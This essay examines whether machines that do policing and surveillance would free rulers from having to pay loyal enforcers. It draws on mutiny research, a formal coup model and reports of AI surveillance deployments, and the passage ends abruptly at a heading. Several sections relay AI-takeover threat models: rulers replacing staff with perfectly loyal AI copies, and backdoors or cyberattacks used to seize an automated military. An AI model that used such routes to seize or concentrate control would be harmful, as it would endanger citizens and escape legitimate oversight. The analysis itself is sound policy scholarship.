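# Unpaid soldiers and unfunded machines: does automated enforcement weaken the fiscal check on rulers or only delay it?

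## How running out of money threatens a ruler

The fiscal check is the limit on a ruler's power that comes from having to pay the people who enforce it. A government that cannot pay its soldiers, police officers and intelligence agents may lose their obedience. Automated enforcement, in which machines and software do most of the work of surveillance, policing or armed force and few people take part, could alter this check. A government does not have to pay machines a salary, and they do not mutiny, but it must still pay for power, spare parts, software and technicians. Whether automation would weaken the fiscal check or only delay it is an open question that nobody appears to have tested directly. Much of the relevant evidence comes from research on armies and the rulers who depend on them.

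### From lost revenue to disobedience

Rulers need paid enforcers because some subjects will strike, protest, rebel or refuse to pay taxes. The sociologist Theda Skocpol observed that mass anger at governments is common but successful revolution is rare, and attributed the difference to the state's coercive apparatus, meaning its army, police and intelligence services. A government can survive mass anger if these hold together. Bellin argued in *The Robustness of Authoritarianism in the Middle East* (2004) that democratisation likewise succeeds only where the coercive apparatus lacks the will or the capacity to crush it.

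An empty treasury can lead to a disobedient army in several steps. Revenue falls, perhaps because the price of an export collapses or a foreign patron stops sending aid. The government borrows while lenders are willing, then falls behind on wages. Or it prints money to pay on time, and inflation has much the same effect less openly, since a soldier whose pay stays fixed while prices double can buy half as much. Soldiers try to make up the difference elsewhere, or complain, first alone and later together. None of these steps is automatic. A ruler short of cash can pay soldiers first and let teachers and pensioners wait, in which case the crisis may never reach the army.

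When the state can guarantee neither salaries nor arms and ammunition, the coercive apparatus "disintegrates from within", as Bellin puts it. The main example is sub-Saharan Africa around 1990, where years of fiscal crisis had weakened many of the region's security forces. Soldiers went unpaid, equipment deteriorated, and opposition movements found room to press for democracy. Twenty-three of forty-two countries there carried out some measure of democratic transition between 1988 and 1994.

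But foreign patrons also withdrew military aid in those years as the cold war waned, and Bellin treats foreign backing as a separate support of the coercive apparatus. Because the African rulers lost funds and patrons at the same time, their cases cannot show how much effect the missing pay had by itself.

Will and capacity can also fail separately. South Korea's government in 1987 had the means to suppress its opponents but not the will, while Benin's in 1989 had the will but not the means. Missing wages can damage both, since unpaid soldiers have less reason to fight and the ruler has fewer to send if they leave.

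### Mutiny, coup, desertion and defection

Soldiers can disobey in several ways, and the risk to the ruler depends on which they choose. *Jumping on the Bandwagon* (Dworschak, 2020) compares these forms of disobedience. Desertion means leaving the force without joining the other side, and a soldier can do it without coordinating with others.

Mutiny is collective disobedience by soldiers who want a grievance addressed but do not seek to rule. Mutineers normally stay in the force and try to attract attention, for instance by seizing their own barracks. Their demands typically concern pay, housing and equipment, according to an analysis at Russia Matters. In January 2017, soldiers in Côte d'Ivoire took over Bouaké, the country's second-largest city, and demanded bonuses, higher pay and better living conditions. The revolt spread to at least eight other cities.

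A coup is an attempt by soldiers or other insiders to replace the ruler. Its plotters have to coordinate in secret and strike at the centre of power, and they often want to keep the army's structure and their own ranks intact. A review at ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, describes mutiny as mainly a tactic of the rank and file, whereas senior officers carry out most coups.

Defection means refusing to defend the ruler or joining the ruler's opponents. Dworschak counts only soldiers who actively change sides, as in Egypt and Tunisia in 2011. Other writers also count soldiers who stay in barracks while a crowd marches on the palace. The wider sense is more useful for studying the fiscal check, because a ruler whom nobody defends can fall even if no soldiers join the rebels.

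In practice one form can turn into another. The Monkey Cage's *The events in Ivory Coast last week were a textbook case* (2017) warns that people inside or outside the army can use a mutiny for their own aims. It also cautions against treating mutinies as simple pay revolts, because soldiers resent the gap between their own pay and privileges and those of their officers, and distrust between the ranks often has a long history. Paying soldiers what they are owed may therefore not be enough to end a revolt that late pay set off.

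### The guardianship dilemma

Even a ruler with money is not safe, because a force strong enough to protect a ruler can also remove one. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma. The ruler can build a strong army and risk a coup, or keep the army weak and risk defeat by rebels or foreign enemies. Coups accounted for more than two-thirds of the unconstitutional changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002.

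McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, reduced the problem to a game between a ruler and a general. The ruler chooses the general's competence, social group and resources. The army's strength, *s*, is competence multiplied by resources. The general then stays loyal or attempts a coup, which succeeds with probability *s*/(*s* + 1), where the 1 represents the ruler's own guards. Next, a threat of size *T* arrives from outside the government, either foreign or domestic, and the army defeats it with probability *s*/(*s* + *T*). A general who survives keeps a benefit *b* from the existing order if he stayed loyal, or gets 1, the full value of ruling, if he seized power. A coup also lowers the general's payoff by *c*, and defeat at any stage leaves him with nothing.

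Loyalty is therefore worth *b* × *s*/(*s* + *T*), and a coup is worth *s*/(*s* + 1) × *s*/(*s* + *T*) − *c*. Comparing the two shows that the general stays loyal when

*T* ≥ (*s*/*c*) × [*s*/(*s* + 1) − (*b* + *c*)].

Surprisingly, a grave threat makes the general more loyal, because he gains little by capturing a government that somebody else is about to destroy. If the ruler and the general both know the size of the threat, no coup occurs in equilibrium. The ruler appoints the most competent general available from a privileged group and withholds some of the resources that the threat calls for if the general's loyalty would otherwise be in doubt.

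McMahon and Slantchev's model has no budget limit and therefore no fiscal crisis. They leave the limit out because it would make a poor ruler keep a small army for reasons unrelated to loyalty. They note that salaries and pensions would act roughly as part of the benefit *b*, so the model can be adapted to represent a fiscal crisis, though they do not do this themselves. The numbers below are invented, and the cost of a coup, *c*, is 0.1 throughout.

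| Situation | Strength *s* | Benefit *b* | Smallest threat that keeps the general loyal | General's choice facing a threat of 16 | Army's chance of defeating that threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the crisis | 4 | 0.4 | 12 | Loyalty | 20% |
| Pay collapses | 4 | 0.2 | 20 | Coup | 20% |
| Equipment decays | 1 | 0.4 | Any | Loyalty | 6% |
| Both happen | 1 | 0.2 | 2 | Loyalty | 6% |

An unpaid army is most likely to turn on the ruler while its weapons still work. If its weapons have decayed too, it may stay loyal because it is too weak for a coup, but it is then of little use against anyone else. Wages can stop from one month to the next while the rifles go on working, so in the early months of a crisis the ruler probably faces an unpaid army that is still well armed.

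In McMahon and Slantchev's model, coups become possible again when the general knows the size of the threat and the ruler does not. A ruler who is fairly sure that the threat is small gives the general only enough resources to meet a small one. The general then stays loyal but cannot cope if the threat turns out to be large. A ruler who expects a large threat provides more, and faces a coup if the threat turns out to be small. McMahon and Slantchev conclude that uncertainty about threats, rather than the threats themselves, makes armies dangerous.

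In *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, Paine (2022) considers two ways an army can be disloyal: it can stage a coup, or it can decline to fight off an uprising or rebellion. Paine argues that dictators fear competent armies less because they might stage coups than because they have good prospects under the next government. Competent armies often survive a change of regime intact, so they have little reason to risk much for the present ruler. However, even a competent army will fight a radical movement that threatens everyone in the old elite.

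Soldiers who have gone months without pay can threaten a ruler by standing aside. This takes less planning than a coup, and they have less to lose by it than soldiers who are paid. But arrears alone do not determine the outcome, because unpaid soldiers may fight on if they expect prison or death from the other side.

### Capacity, transfer and signal

An unpaid army can hurt a ruler by reducing the ruler's capacity to use force, taking weapons and skills to opponents, and showing everyone that the regime is weak. These harms often occur together, but they have different causes and develop at different speeds.

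Capacity falls when soldiers desert, refuse orders or stop maintaining their equipment. Transfer happens when they change sides, giving the rebels the rifles and training that the ruler loses. Inkstick's *Civil Workshopping Part II* reports figures from the political scientist Theodore McLauchlin on how often armies splinter like this. In 11.2 per cent of armed takeovers, the splintering of the army caused the rebellion, as in Lebanon in 1976. Coups made up just over 13 per cent, and in 75 per cent forces outside the army took up arms. Armies splinter for many reasons besides pay, so the 11.2 per cent figure shows that large-scale transfer is a real danger, but not how often arrears cause it.

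When soldiers go missing, the signal of weakness can do a ruler more harm than the loss of the soldiers themselves. Troops prefer not to fight on the losing side, and Dworschak, drawing on earlier research, writes that once some of them conclude that the government will fall, the risk of further defections surges. Large-scale defections followed Mikhail Gorbachev's decision in 1989 not to intervene against the uprisings in East Germany, although that decision took no weapons from the East German forces. Foreign governments also watch for signs of weakness. *Military Insubordination and International Coercion* (2025) argues that mutiny leaves a state more open to coercion from abroad because it helps adversaries tell weak targets from strong ones by "affecting" and "revealing", terms that seem to match capacity and signal fairly closely.

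Unpaid soldiers who desert can reduce a ruler's capacity to enforce, take their rifles to the rebels, and signal to others that the ruler is weak. A camera that breaks for lack of a spare part also reduces capacity, but it doesn't arm the rebels, and it reveals weakness only if somebody notices that it is broken.

### Automated enforcement in late 2026

Most automated enforcement today consists of cameras, facial recognition and data analysis. Hong Kong's police activated facial recognition across the city's SmartView camera network on 16 November 2026. The new software also monitors crowds and reads licence plates (CNA, *Hong Kong rolls out AI facial recognition across CCTV network*, 2026), and the target is 60,000 cameras by 2028 (The Standard, *Police to add AI facial recognition to Smart View CCTV system*, 2026). In the United States, the private company Flock Safety has licence-plate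 cameras in over 6,000 cities, according to a comparison of six deployed systems (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, *From Democracies to Autocracies*, 2026).

The police do not always pay for such tools. Eight Arizona agencies ran more than 110,000 searches on Flock's network without paid contracts, according to reporting collected in the daily surveillance news digest Crow's Nest (*At least eight Arizona law enforcement…*, 2026). Poorer governments often buy on credit. *AI and the New Machinery of African Repression* (African Arguments, 2026) relays figures showing that eleven African governments have spent more than $2 billion on AI surveillance for cities, over $470 million of it in Nigeria. Chinese firms and banks supply or finance much of the equipment. The article contrasts these governments with older dictatorships, which had to pay for informants, prisons and police files.

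The data systems behind the cameras vary in sophistication. In Xinjiang, in western China, a platform called IJOP combines biometric, medical, location and communications records, yet investigators found that fairly simple rules determine whom the police detain. Moscow's metro introduced Sfera so that riders could pay fares by facial recognition. By 2022 the police had used it to detain 141 residents over protests, and past protesters told reporters of arrests ahead of large holidays. In Gaza the Israeli military used a system called Lavender to recommend targets. Sania and colleagues cite reports that analysts spent only 20 seconds checking each target, so having a human reviewer may add very little.

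Drones and robots play a smaller role. Crow's Nest lists three drone docks that the sheriff's office in Forsyth County has installed to cover 200 square miles, and a command centre where police in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh combine drone feeds with facial recognition. In Hangzhou, in eastern China, 15 traffic robots have been in use since May. They have no guns and cannot make arrests. Their maker, SUPCON, says there are nearly 50 in about eight cities and expects close to 200 by the end of the year, according to AsiaOne's *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers* (2026). American use has been modest, with 21 or more security robot systems deployed across the country in the past decade, according to Iowa Public Radio's *The rise and fall of AI-assisted robot guards and cops* (2026).

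People still do most of the stopping and arresting. The Hangzhou robots spot violations and issue warnings, but human officers do the enforcing, as Popa reports in *China's robot traffic police can do almost everything except stop you* (2026). Hong Kong's police told Zhao that officers review whatever the camera network flags before they act (*Hong Kong's AI-powered surveillance camera network also safeguards national security*, 2026). A facial-recognition van that scanned crowds in Southampton, in southern England, led to four arrests, according to Crow's Nest's *Southampton police deploy facial recognition* (2026).

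Arrest counts may understate the effect of surveillance. Bencherif, in *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship* (2026), argues that it works mainly by deterrence: organisers who know that the police can identify them often call off the protest, so the police don't have to break it up. If that is right, a ruler could manage with far fewer officers in ordinary times. But large protests still took place in Kenya in 2024 and 2025, even though the country had spent $219 million on surveillance systems. Amnesty International linked the crackdown on them to at least 128 deaths and more than 3,000 arrests.

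## Three answers: the check is removed, delayed or made stronger

Most writers on automated enforcement ask whether machines would carry out orders that soldiers might refuse. They seldom ask what happens when the ruler runs out of money, but their arguments imply different answers. If a ruler with machines no longer needs to buy loyalty, the fiscal check disappears. If the machines still need parts, electricity and technicians, the check may only take longer to work. A ruler who replaces soldiers with imported machines may even become more vulnerable to a shortage of money.

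### Enforcers without wages

In a 2016 post on Duck of Minerva, a blog about world politics, Roff argued that authoritarian leaders would want autonomous weapons to use against their own people rather than other states. The argument builds on selectorate theory, in which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and others explain how leaders keep power. A leader needs a winning coalition, a group of supporters large enough to keep the leader in office. The leader picks this coalition from the selectorate, the wider group with some say in who rules. Coalition members expect money, jobs or status in return for their support.

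Autonomous weapons could do the work of a large police force or militia, especially if the leader linked them to systems that track people's movements, faces and online activity. Roff writes that leaders "do not need to pay them rents", meaning the rewards that buy continued support. The leader would face no demands for higher pay or opposition to a policy from machines. The leader could also use the weapons to frighten members of the winning coalition into supporting the regime without rewards.

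Roff considers two objections. The first is that leaders need institutions, and the people in them will want something in return for their support. Roff accepts this but replies that every oppressive regime so far has relied on human beings, who are corruptible and fickle, so history is a poor guide to one that doesn't rely on them. The second is that people eventually rise up against constant surveillance and terror. Roff is more cautious here, saying that a leader might survive, depending on the type of regime, its technology, and its access to foreign aid and "free resources" (roughly, revenues that do not come from taxing the population's work).

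That condition matters for the fiscal check because a fiscal crisis often begins with the loss of this kind of income. Roff explains how automation could lower the price of loyalty while money is still coming in, but does not discuss a ruler who can no longer pay for the machines.

Tokson (2025), in *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance*, applies similar reasoning to the police. Cheap cameras, drones and robots would give a ruler the deterrent effect of a huge police force without its payroll. A commander could monopolise force in an area with far fewer officers, and in the extreme case one person could dominate it with no human allies. Machines would also be more obedient. When South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law in 2024 and sent troops to the National Assembly, the soldiers did not fire on the staff and legislators who pushed them back. Tokson argues that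 automated systems would not hesitate. Pay plays no part in this example, so a ruler might want to automate even with a full treasury.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states have served human interests partly because they needed human workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and that they will need them less as AI takes over the work. The paper applies this argument to security forces. These forces could overthrow a government or let others do so, so it cannot treat them too badly or do too much harm to the part of the population they come from. Units and individuals can also refuse particular orders. Automation weakens both restraints, and AI surveillance might allow a state to stop unrest before it grows.

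Kulveit and colleagues also expect cost to push governments towards automation, since AI systems may be expensive to introduce but cheaper than human officials in the long run. They compare an automated state to a rentier state, which lives on oil or similar income and depends little on its taxpayers. A government that could live on taxes from AI companies would also need its citizens less. But the comparison counts against the view that the fiscal check would vanish, because a government with one main source of income is in serious trouble when that source fails.

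Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar go furthest, in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They write that even dictators rely on other people today, but that advanced AI could end this by replacing soldiers, civil servants and workers with systems loyal to a single person. Strikes would lose their force because AI could do the strikers' jobs. A ruler who had seized power with the help of loyal supporters could then replace those supporters too.

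They have in mind AI that surpasses top human experts and can control robots capable of replacing soldiers and manual workers. In April 2025 they described such AI as far beyond the systems of the time. They do not expect AI to obey one leader by default, since there would be pressure to make military systems follow the law. But they worry that a head of state could overcome that pressure, particularly during a war or another emergency.

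MacAskill and Moorhouse make much the same case in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They suggest that a regime could make loyalty permanent by saving a copy of a perfectly loyal AI model and repeatedly replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies, which no ruler can do with a human army.

Even a perfectly loyal machine costs money to run. Forethought cites a rough estimate of $18 an hour for a humanoid robot, including a share of its purchase price, which mass production might bring below $1. The blogger Noah Smith treats cost as decisive. In *Drones are about to upheave society in a way we haven't seen in 700 years*, he predicted that people power would become obsolete on the day robot armies became more cost-effective than infantry. He returns to the idea in *The future of war is the future of society*, on his blog Noahpinion, arguing that guns gave ordinary people power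 because infantry were cheap and easy to train, and that autonomous drones may one day be cheaper still "at any scale". A ruler in a crisis could keep a cheaper force running on less revenue, but could still fail to pay for it.

### A small staff and slow decay

As long as people have to operate and repair the machines, supporters of the claim that automation removes the fiscal check need to explain why a ruler short of money could keep these people. A comment below Roff's post on Duck of Minerva offers part of an answer. Even if riot-control robots still needed a good deal of remote supervision, there could be fewer operators than there had been riot police, and digital records would make the operators easier to watch. They would also be less willing than combat troops to risk their lives. A few armed loyalists could manage many unarmed operators if the operators worked in only a few places.

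An article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine about security, similarly argues that a regime's most loyal people can supervise drones from central locations, so a ruler has to persuade far fewer personnel to use force on fellow citizens. Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defence, predicted in December 2015 that authoritarian regimes would "naturally gravitate towards totally automated solutions" because they regard people as the weak link.

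Both arguments concern supervision more than pay. The operators in the comment obey partly because armed loyalists stand nearby, and those loyalists are also enforcers who expect a salary. Still, a ruler can pay hundreds of guards and operators much more easily than tens of thousands of soldiers.

It would also help the ruler if machines without upkeep failed slowly and few people noticed. Nobody appears to have published this claim as part of an argument about rulers' finances. The full argument therefore has to be reconstructed, and it could run as follows:

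1. A ruler survives a crisis as long as enforcement stays above the breaking point, the level of working capacity below which the ruler can no longer suppress a serious challenge.
2. Soldiers and police officers who go unpaid may stop obeying within a short time, and large numbers can do so at once.
3. Machines do not react to missing wages. Without upkeep they fail one after another over a long period, and the ruler's opponents do not notice many of the failures.
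4. The machines need only a small technical staff, which the ruler can afford to pay well even after revenue collapses.
5. Good pay and close supervision keep that staff loyal throughout the crisis.
6. The crisis ends, or the ruler finds new money, before enforcement falls below the breaking point.
7. A ruler with automated enforcement therefore survives fiscal crises that would bring down a ruler who depends on soldiers.

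Roff, Tokson, and Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to think that machines do not need wages. The commenter and *War on the Rocks* support the idea of a small, closely watched staff, but neither says what it would cost. The sixth step has no obvious advocate, but without it the argument shows only that the ruler falls later. The conclusion would also have to cover "most fiscal crises" to support the claim that the check is gone altogether, because many rulers with ordinary armies already survive an occasional short crisis.

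The steps also depend on one another. If the technicians leave, the machines will fail faster. If opponents discover that half the cameras are not working, they may organise a bigger challenge, and the ruler will need more working machines to meet it. The fourth step includes only salaries, not spare parts, electricity, data links and software licences, which could cost more than the staff.

Forethought describes AI that could avoid some of these difficulties. If AI systems and robots did the repairs as well as the policing, the ruler would no longer need to keep human technicians loyal. But the ruler would still have to buy energy and parts for the machines, perhaps from foreign companies.

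In *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Debate over Drone Proliferation*, Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann expect that drones won't be decisive in conflicts between states, because air defences can shoot them down. But they expect governments to keep using drones against domestic opponents. Protesters and most rebels have little air defence, so a force too weak to deter a foreign army might still be enough to keep a ruler in office. The argument therefore doesn't require machines that could win a war.

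### The bill still falls due

In 2013, members of LessWrong, a forum about rationality and artificial intelligence, argued over how many people a robot army would need. The discussion began with *Near-Term Risk*, a post responding to a talk by the novelist Daniel Suarez about drones that can kill without a human decision. The post added that drones, unlike soldiers, cannot revolt, and that building robots might cost less than training and paying an army.

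One participant accepted that a robot army might need fewer people than a human one, but said the number would be "not that small" because of logistics, maintenance and programming. Another estimated that a robot army would need 269,511 people if it took as many programmers as Microsoft had employees, and as many engineers and factory workers as Boeing had. That was 0.22 per cent of the 120 million Americans fit for military service, or 0.44 per cent if maintenance and logistics doubled the total.

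A participant, Rolf, objected that the actual US armed forces had only a few million members and proposed 5 per cent as a much better estimate. Even that looks low, because 269,511 people would be about 9 per cent of a force of three million. Two large companies are a crude model for the staff of a robot army, and the figures mainly show how much the answer depends on the comparison. The figures also combine the people who build the machines, whom a ruler can do without for a while, with the people who keep them running.

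Rolf's more important objection was that lethal autonomy differs from operational autonomy. A drone that chooses its own targets still needs people to fuel it, load it and launch it in the right direction, and somebody has to convince those people the job needs doing. According to figures in the thread, a Predator drone required 168 support personnel and an F-16 fighter about 100.

Another participant pointed out that the Predator figure covered 24 hours in the air, while an F-16 could stay up for only three or four. By that measure, the drone needs 7 people per hour of flight and the fighter roughly 25 to 33. The better comparison depends on the job. A ruler who wants to watch a restless city probably cares more about hours in the air than about the number of aircraft, so the drone would require fewer staff, but still some.

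The participant who made the estimate in the *Near-Term Risk* thread also suggested that a tyrant could use the finished robots to force the technicians to keep working. Rolf doubted this because a commander cannot easily threaten ground crews with the drones they are supposed to launch, and ordering the next base to attack them would start a civil war within the armed forces. The first participant replied that control could spread step by step, with a small group using a few drones to coerce a larger group into operating more.

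Another commenter in the thread expected drone armies to obey better than human ones in the short term, but warned that maintenance would become a big problem without a stable central authority and its infrastructure. The commenter cited a tyrant putting down a rebellion as an example of such an authority, so the warning was not about rulers who are firmly in power. It matters in a fiscal crisis only if the crisis also disrupts the workshops, power supply and transport that the ruler relies on.

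One commenter came closest to an economic argument. They expected drones that return fire automatically to be very expensive to build and maintain, and said that this expense meant the labour of thousands of people somewhere in the process. Someone else disagreed because hobbyists had built autonomous paintball guns on limited budgets. If the first commenter was right, a ruler who replaces soldiers with machines still supports a large workforce, but pays many of these workers indirectly, by buying goods and services from factories, power stations and software companies.

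The participants were worried about tyrants with robots rather than about fiscal crises, but their points suggest that automation delays the fiscal check. A ruler who stops paying a factory keeps the machines it has already delivered, and they go on working while the batteries and spare parts last. Then the staff begin to leave broken machines unrepaired, and enforcement weakens until a challenge that the ruler could once have suppressed succeeds.

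Delay might not help the ruler much if the crisis drags on, because neglected repairs pile up and paying this month's bills does not fix what broke last month. But delay is valuable to a ruler whose income may recover. One who holds out for a year until export prices rise or a new lender appears has escaped that crisis, and it makes little difference that the machines would eventually have failed.

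### New ways to lose control

Automation could also make the fiscal check stronger, which is the most surprising of the three answers. Nobody appears to have defended this view in full, so the argument for it has to be pieced together from related work and from what machines need. The argument is strongest for a country that imports its enforcement machines and weakest for one that makes them.

One reason is that a government can pay its soldiers in currency it prints itself, while a foreign company that sells camera parts or software will usually want dollars or another currency the government cannot print. Soldiers may also accept promises, land, food or a chance to loot, and some will fight unpaid for a cause or out of fear, but a drone cannot operate without a charged battery.

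A foreign supplier can also stop helping without the coordination a mutiny takes. Before a mutiny, thousands of soldiers have to learn that others share their anger and will act on it. A supplier can stop shipping parts, refuse to renew a licence or switch off a remote service, which could affect equipment across the country at once. The supplier's government might order this for political reasons even if the ruler is paying. A ruler whose machines come from a foreign patron could lose money and equipment together if aid dries up during a crisis, as it did in sub-Saharan Africa around 1990.

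Shared software creates another weakness. Forethought warns that someone with far better hacking tools than everyone else could break into many military systems at once, disabling some and taking over others. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by MacAskill and Moorhouse, lists backdoors, insiders and cyberattacks as ways to seize an automated military. It adds that a cyberattack is especially attractive to an enemy because it can both disable a force and give the attacker control of it.

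Neither work connects hacking with a shortage of money, but a government that has cut its security staff and stopped paying for software updates is easier to hack. If opponents capture a fleet of armed drones this way, they gain the armed force that deserting soldiers would have brought them, perhaps in a single night.

If only a few technicians know how to keep the system running, they could also threaten to leave unless the ruler raises their pay, a tactic economists call hold-up. The threat is most effective during a crisis, when the ruler most needs the machines and has the least time to train replacements. An ordinary soldier who strikes alone has less bargaining power, because another soldier can usually take over the same post.

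A ruler who has dismissed most of the army may then have little to fall back on. An automated anti-aircraft gun can't be reassigned to guard the palace gate, as a human crew with rifles could be. Rulers who keep a large army alongside their machines avoid this danger, but they still have to pay the soldiers.

The advantages may well outweigh these weaknesses. A supplier that has lent the ruler money may want the ruler to survive and repay it, and so may provide parts on credit. A cautious ruler can stockpile parts before a crisis or buy from several countries. Above all, a foreign supplier has much less to gain than a general from taking the ruler's place. Given the guardianship dilemma, a machine that depends on foreign parts may still be a safer guard than an ambitious officer.

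### Where the disagreement lies

Several of these disputes are about values or about AI that does not exist yet. But much of the disagreement over the fiscal check comes down to five questions of fact:

1. **How fast do soldiers turn on a ruler who stops paying them?** If they usually mutiny or desert within weeks, machines that keep working for a year would be a great advantage. If armies often put up with a year of arrears, the advantage is much smaller, and the contrast between sudden disloyalty and slow decay begins to break down.

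2. **How do enforcement machines fail without upkeep?** Removing the check requires slow decay, with most machines still working when the crisis ends. A network that stops because one server, power line or licence has failed would behave more like an army that deserts in a day.

3. **Who notices the failures?** Opponents who believe that every camera works may stay at home long after many of them have gone dark. But a ruler who believes the same thing may send too small a force to meet a protest, or learn that the drones cannot fly only after ordering them to take off. Technicians probably know first, and could warn the ruler, keep quiet or tell somebody else.

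4. **What does the technical staff cost, and would it stay loyal?** A few hundred well-paid engineers might be easy to afford, but a count that includes contractors, guards and repair crews could be many times larger. Even a staff that the ruler can afford might leave for better work abroad, hold out for more money or sabotage the system for reasons unrelated to pay.

5. **How long do fiscal crises last?** Machines that stay above the breaking point for eighteen months would carry a ruler through a one-year crisis but not a three-year one. If most crises are short, postponing the check may be almost as good for the ruler as removing it. In a long crisis the ruler needs new money, cheaper upkeep or human enforcers who will work without pay.

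## How quickly unpaid soldiers turn on a ruler

The claim that a ruler can lose an unpaid army in a day could mean that soldiers revolt soon after the first missed payday, or that a revolt moves quickly once it begins. Researchers know a fair amount about how revolts unfold but much less about how long soldiers wait before revolting, and the wait matters more for a comparison with machines.

### What the mutiny counts show

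The most detailed count of mutinies covers Africa. In *Mutiny in Africa, 1950-2018*, Schiel, Powell and Faulkner found 191 possible mutinies in newspaper archives and specialist publications. They reviewed each case separately, rechecked the sources when they disagreed, and kept 159, including nine that they considered only likely. They counted a revolt once even if it spread to several cities, and left out desertions and revolts by police officers or former soldiers.

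Only eight of the 159 mutinies, or 5 per cent, turned into coup attempts. One of the eight began over pay and brought down a ruler within a day. On 23 December 1999 about 50 soldiers in Abidjan, Côte d'Ivoire, protested that they had not received bonuses for peacekeeping in the Central African Republic. Talks failed, and on 24 December General Robert Guéï took power. But the president, Henri Konan Bédié, was already widely unpopular, so the missing bonuses may have been the trigger for the coup more than its cause.

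A mutiny may also make a coup more likely later. Schiel and colleagues estimate the yearly chance of a coup attempt at 2.1 per cent one year after a mutiny and 1 per cent after ten years. The link weakens when they allow for how recently the country had its last coup attempt, with a p-value of 0.12. If mutinies had no effect, a link at least this strong would still appear by chance about one time in eight. Some countries may have troubled armies that are prone to both mutinies and coups.

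The African count is also too low. Powell is preparing a new version that runs through 2024 and adds over 100 mutinies. Newspapers are unlikely to miss a mutiny that ends in a coup, so most of the additions are probably smaller revolts that ended quietly. If so, fewer than 5 per cent of mutinies become coup attempts.

*Introducing the Military Mutinies and Defections Database (MMDD), 1945–2017* (Johnson, 2021) provides worldwide figures. It counts a mutiny only if at least 12 soldiers take part, according to an excerpt on a military justice blog, *Military mutinies and defections* (2024). More than a third of the mutinies were violent, and 6 per cent involved civilian deaths. They were most common in anocracies, regimes between democracy and autocracy. *Foreign Legionnaires and Military Mutinies* (Escribà-Folch, Faulkner and Mehrl, 2025) uses Johnson's data and a list of coups to count 474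 mutinies and 474 coup attempts between 1946 and 2018. Even in 2012, the peak year, no more than one country in eight had a mutiny.

Mutinies are clearly linked to money. In Africa, they were less likely in richer countries and when the economy was growing. Escribà-Folch and colleagues, citing earlier research, add that higher military spending per soldier lowers the risk, although such spending covers fuel and weapons as well as wages.

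Maggie Dwyer's work shows the link with pay most clearly. She studied 71 mutinies in West and Central Africa between 1960 and 2014 and interviewed 50 former mutineers. Pay and other material problems were the most frequent grievance, according to Kim Yi Dionne's review of Dwyer's book on the website Almendron. Another reviewer, Codjo (2021), notes in *Maggie Dwyer. Soldiers in Revolt* that most of the revolts took place in capital cities and only 20 per cent in rural units. An unpaid garrison in the capital is more dangerous to a ruler than one on a distant border.

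### Armies that went unpaid and did nothing

Researchers have counted revolts, but nobody appears to have counted the unpaid armies that did not revolt. Without that count, researchers cannot work out how likely an unpaid army is to mutiny, or how soon.

There may be many such armies, especially under harsh rulers. Almost three-quarters of Dwyer's 71 mutinies happened in countries that Freedom House rated "free" or "partly free". Dwyer argues that soldiers mutiny when they think their leaders will respond. In Gambia, a series of mutinies in the 1990s ended as Yahya Jammeh's rule became more authoritarian. The Broker's *Bringing stability elsewhere, taking instability home* reports that Nigerian soldiers on one peacekeeping mission had far worse conditions than colleagues from other countries, but did not rebel on their return because they knew the regime would not give way.

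West and Central Africa had 14 mutinies between 1960 and 1989 and 65 between 1990 and 2019, while coup attempts fell from 69 to 46. The rise in mutinies since the cold war is hard to interpret. De Bruin (2021), in *Review Essay 60*, points out that soldiers may have had more grievances in the later period or just more opportunity to express them.

Some armies also own businesses, which give them income that doesn't pass through the treasury. In a fiscal crisis, these businesses could keep soldiers fed when the government can't, or they could anger the ranks if officers keep the profits. *Bread, butter, barricade* (2025) examines the link between military businesses and mutinies, and notes that no one had previously studied empirically how such businesses affect ordinary soldiers.

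A dictator with unpaid troops may therefore hear fewer complaints than an elected president would, but soldiers who are afraid to mutiny can still desert, take second jobs or refuse to fight.

### Côte d'Ivoire in 2017

The mutiny that began in Bouaké on 6 January 2017 shows how quickly soldiers can act. *Mutiny in Côte d'Ivoire* (Schiel, Faulkner and Powell, 2017) describes how soldiers broke into an armoury in the early morning, seized police stations and closed the roads into the city. Within hours, soldiers in Daloa and Korhogo had also mutinied. Within a day there were mutinies in as many as nine cities, including Abidjan. Soldiers also briefly held the defence minister.

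On 8 January the government agreed to pay 8,500 soldiers about $19,000 each in two instalments. President Alassane Ouattara also dismissed the heads of the army, the police and the gendarmerie, a paramilitary police force. Nobody died in this first mutiny, according to the conflict monitor ACLED.

Under the settlement, each soldier stood to receive more than 13 times the country's annual income per head of about $1,400, for a total of between $150 million and $160 million. The government agreed to it during a slump in the price of cocoa, which had fallen from over $3,100 a tonne in June 2016 to $2,250 when the mutiny started.

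But these soldiers had been waiting for years. Most were former rebels who had helped bring Ouattara to power in the civil war that ended in 2011. They wanted money for the time they had fought for him unpaid, according to African Arguments' *The mutiny may be over, but the army's problems are not*, and some of their claims dated back to a 2007 peace agreement. Many had already mutinied in November 2014, partly over arrears from 2009 to 2011. That revolt lasted about a day and ended with a promise of payment.

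The January deal encouraged other soldiers to mutiny. Gendarmes in Yamoussoukro did so within days. In February, special forces in Adiaké, who reportedly received only $80 of their $400 monthly salary, revolted as well. The government took a harder line with them, and within a week they had apologised and asked for a pardon.

Then the government tried to avoid paying the second instalment. On 11 May a spokesman for the January mutineers announced on national television that they were dropping all their financial demands. Many of the men he spoke for had not agreed to this. The next day soldiers were on the streets again in Abidjan, Bouaké and two other cities, and by 16 May the government had promised each of them about $8,400 immediately and the rest at the end of June.

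The defence minister said the state's coffers were empty. To find the money, the government cancelled plans for schools, health centres and cultural centres, and delayed a large extension of the electricity network. Civil servants had also been protesting over wages and pensions, but one mutineer pointed out that soldiers, unlike teachers, had guns.

The same group of men put up with unpaid claims for at least three years before mutinying in 2014, but waited only a day in May 2017. By then they knew who would join and that the government would probably pay. A ruler who has bought off one mutiny should expect soldiers to wait less time before the next.

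### Mutiny as bargaining

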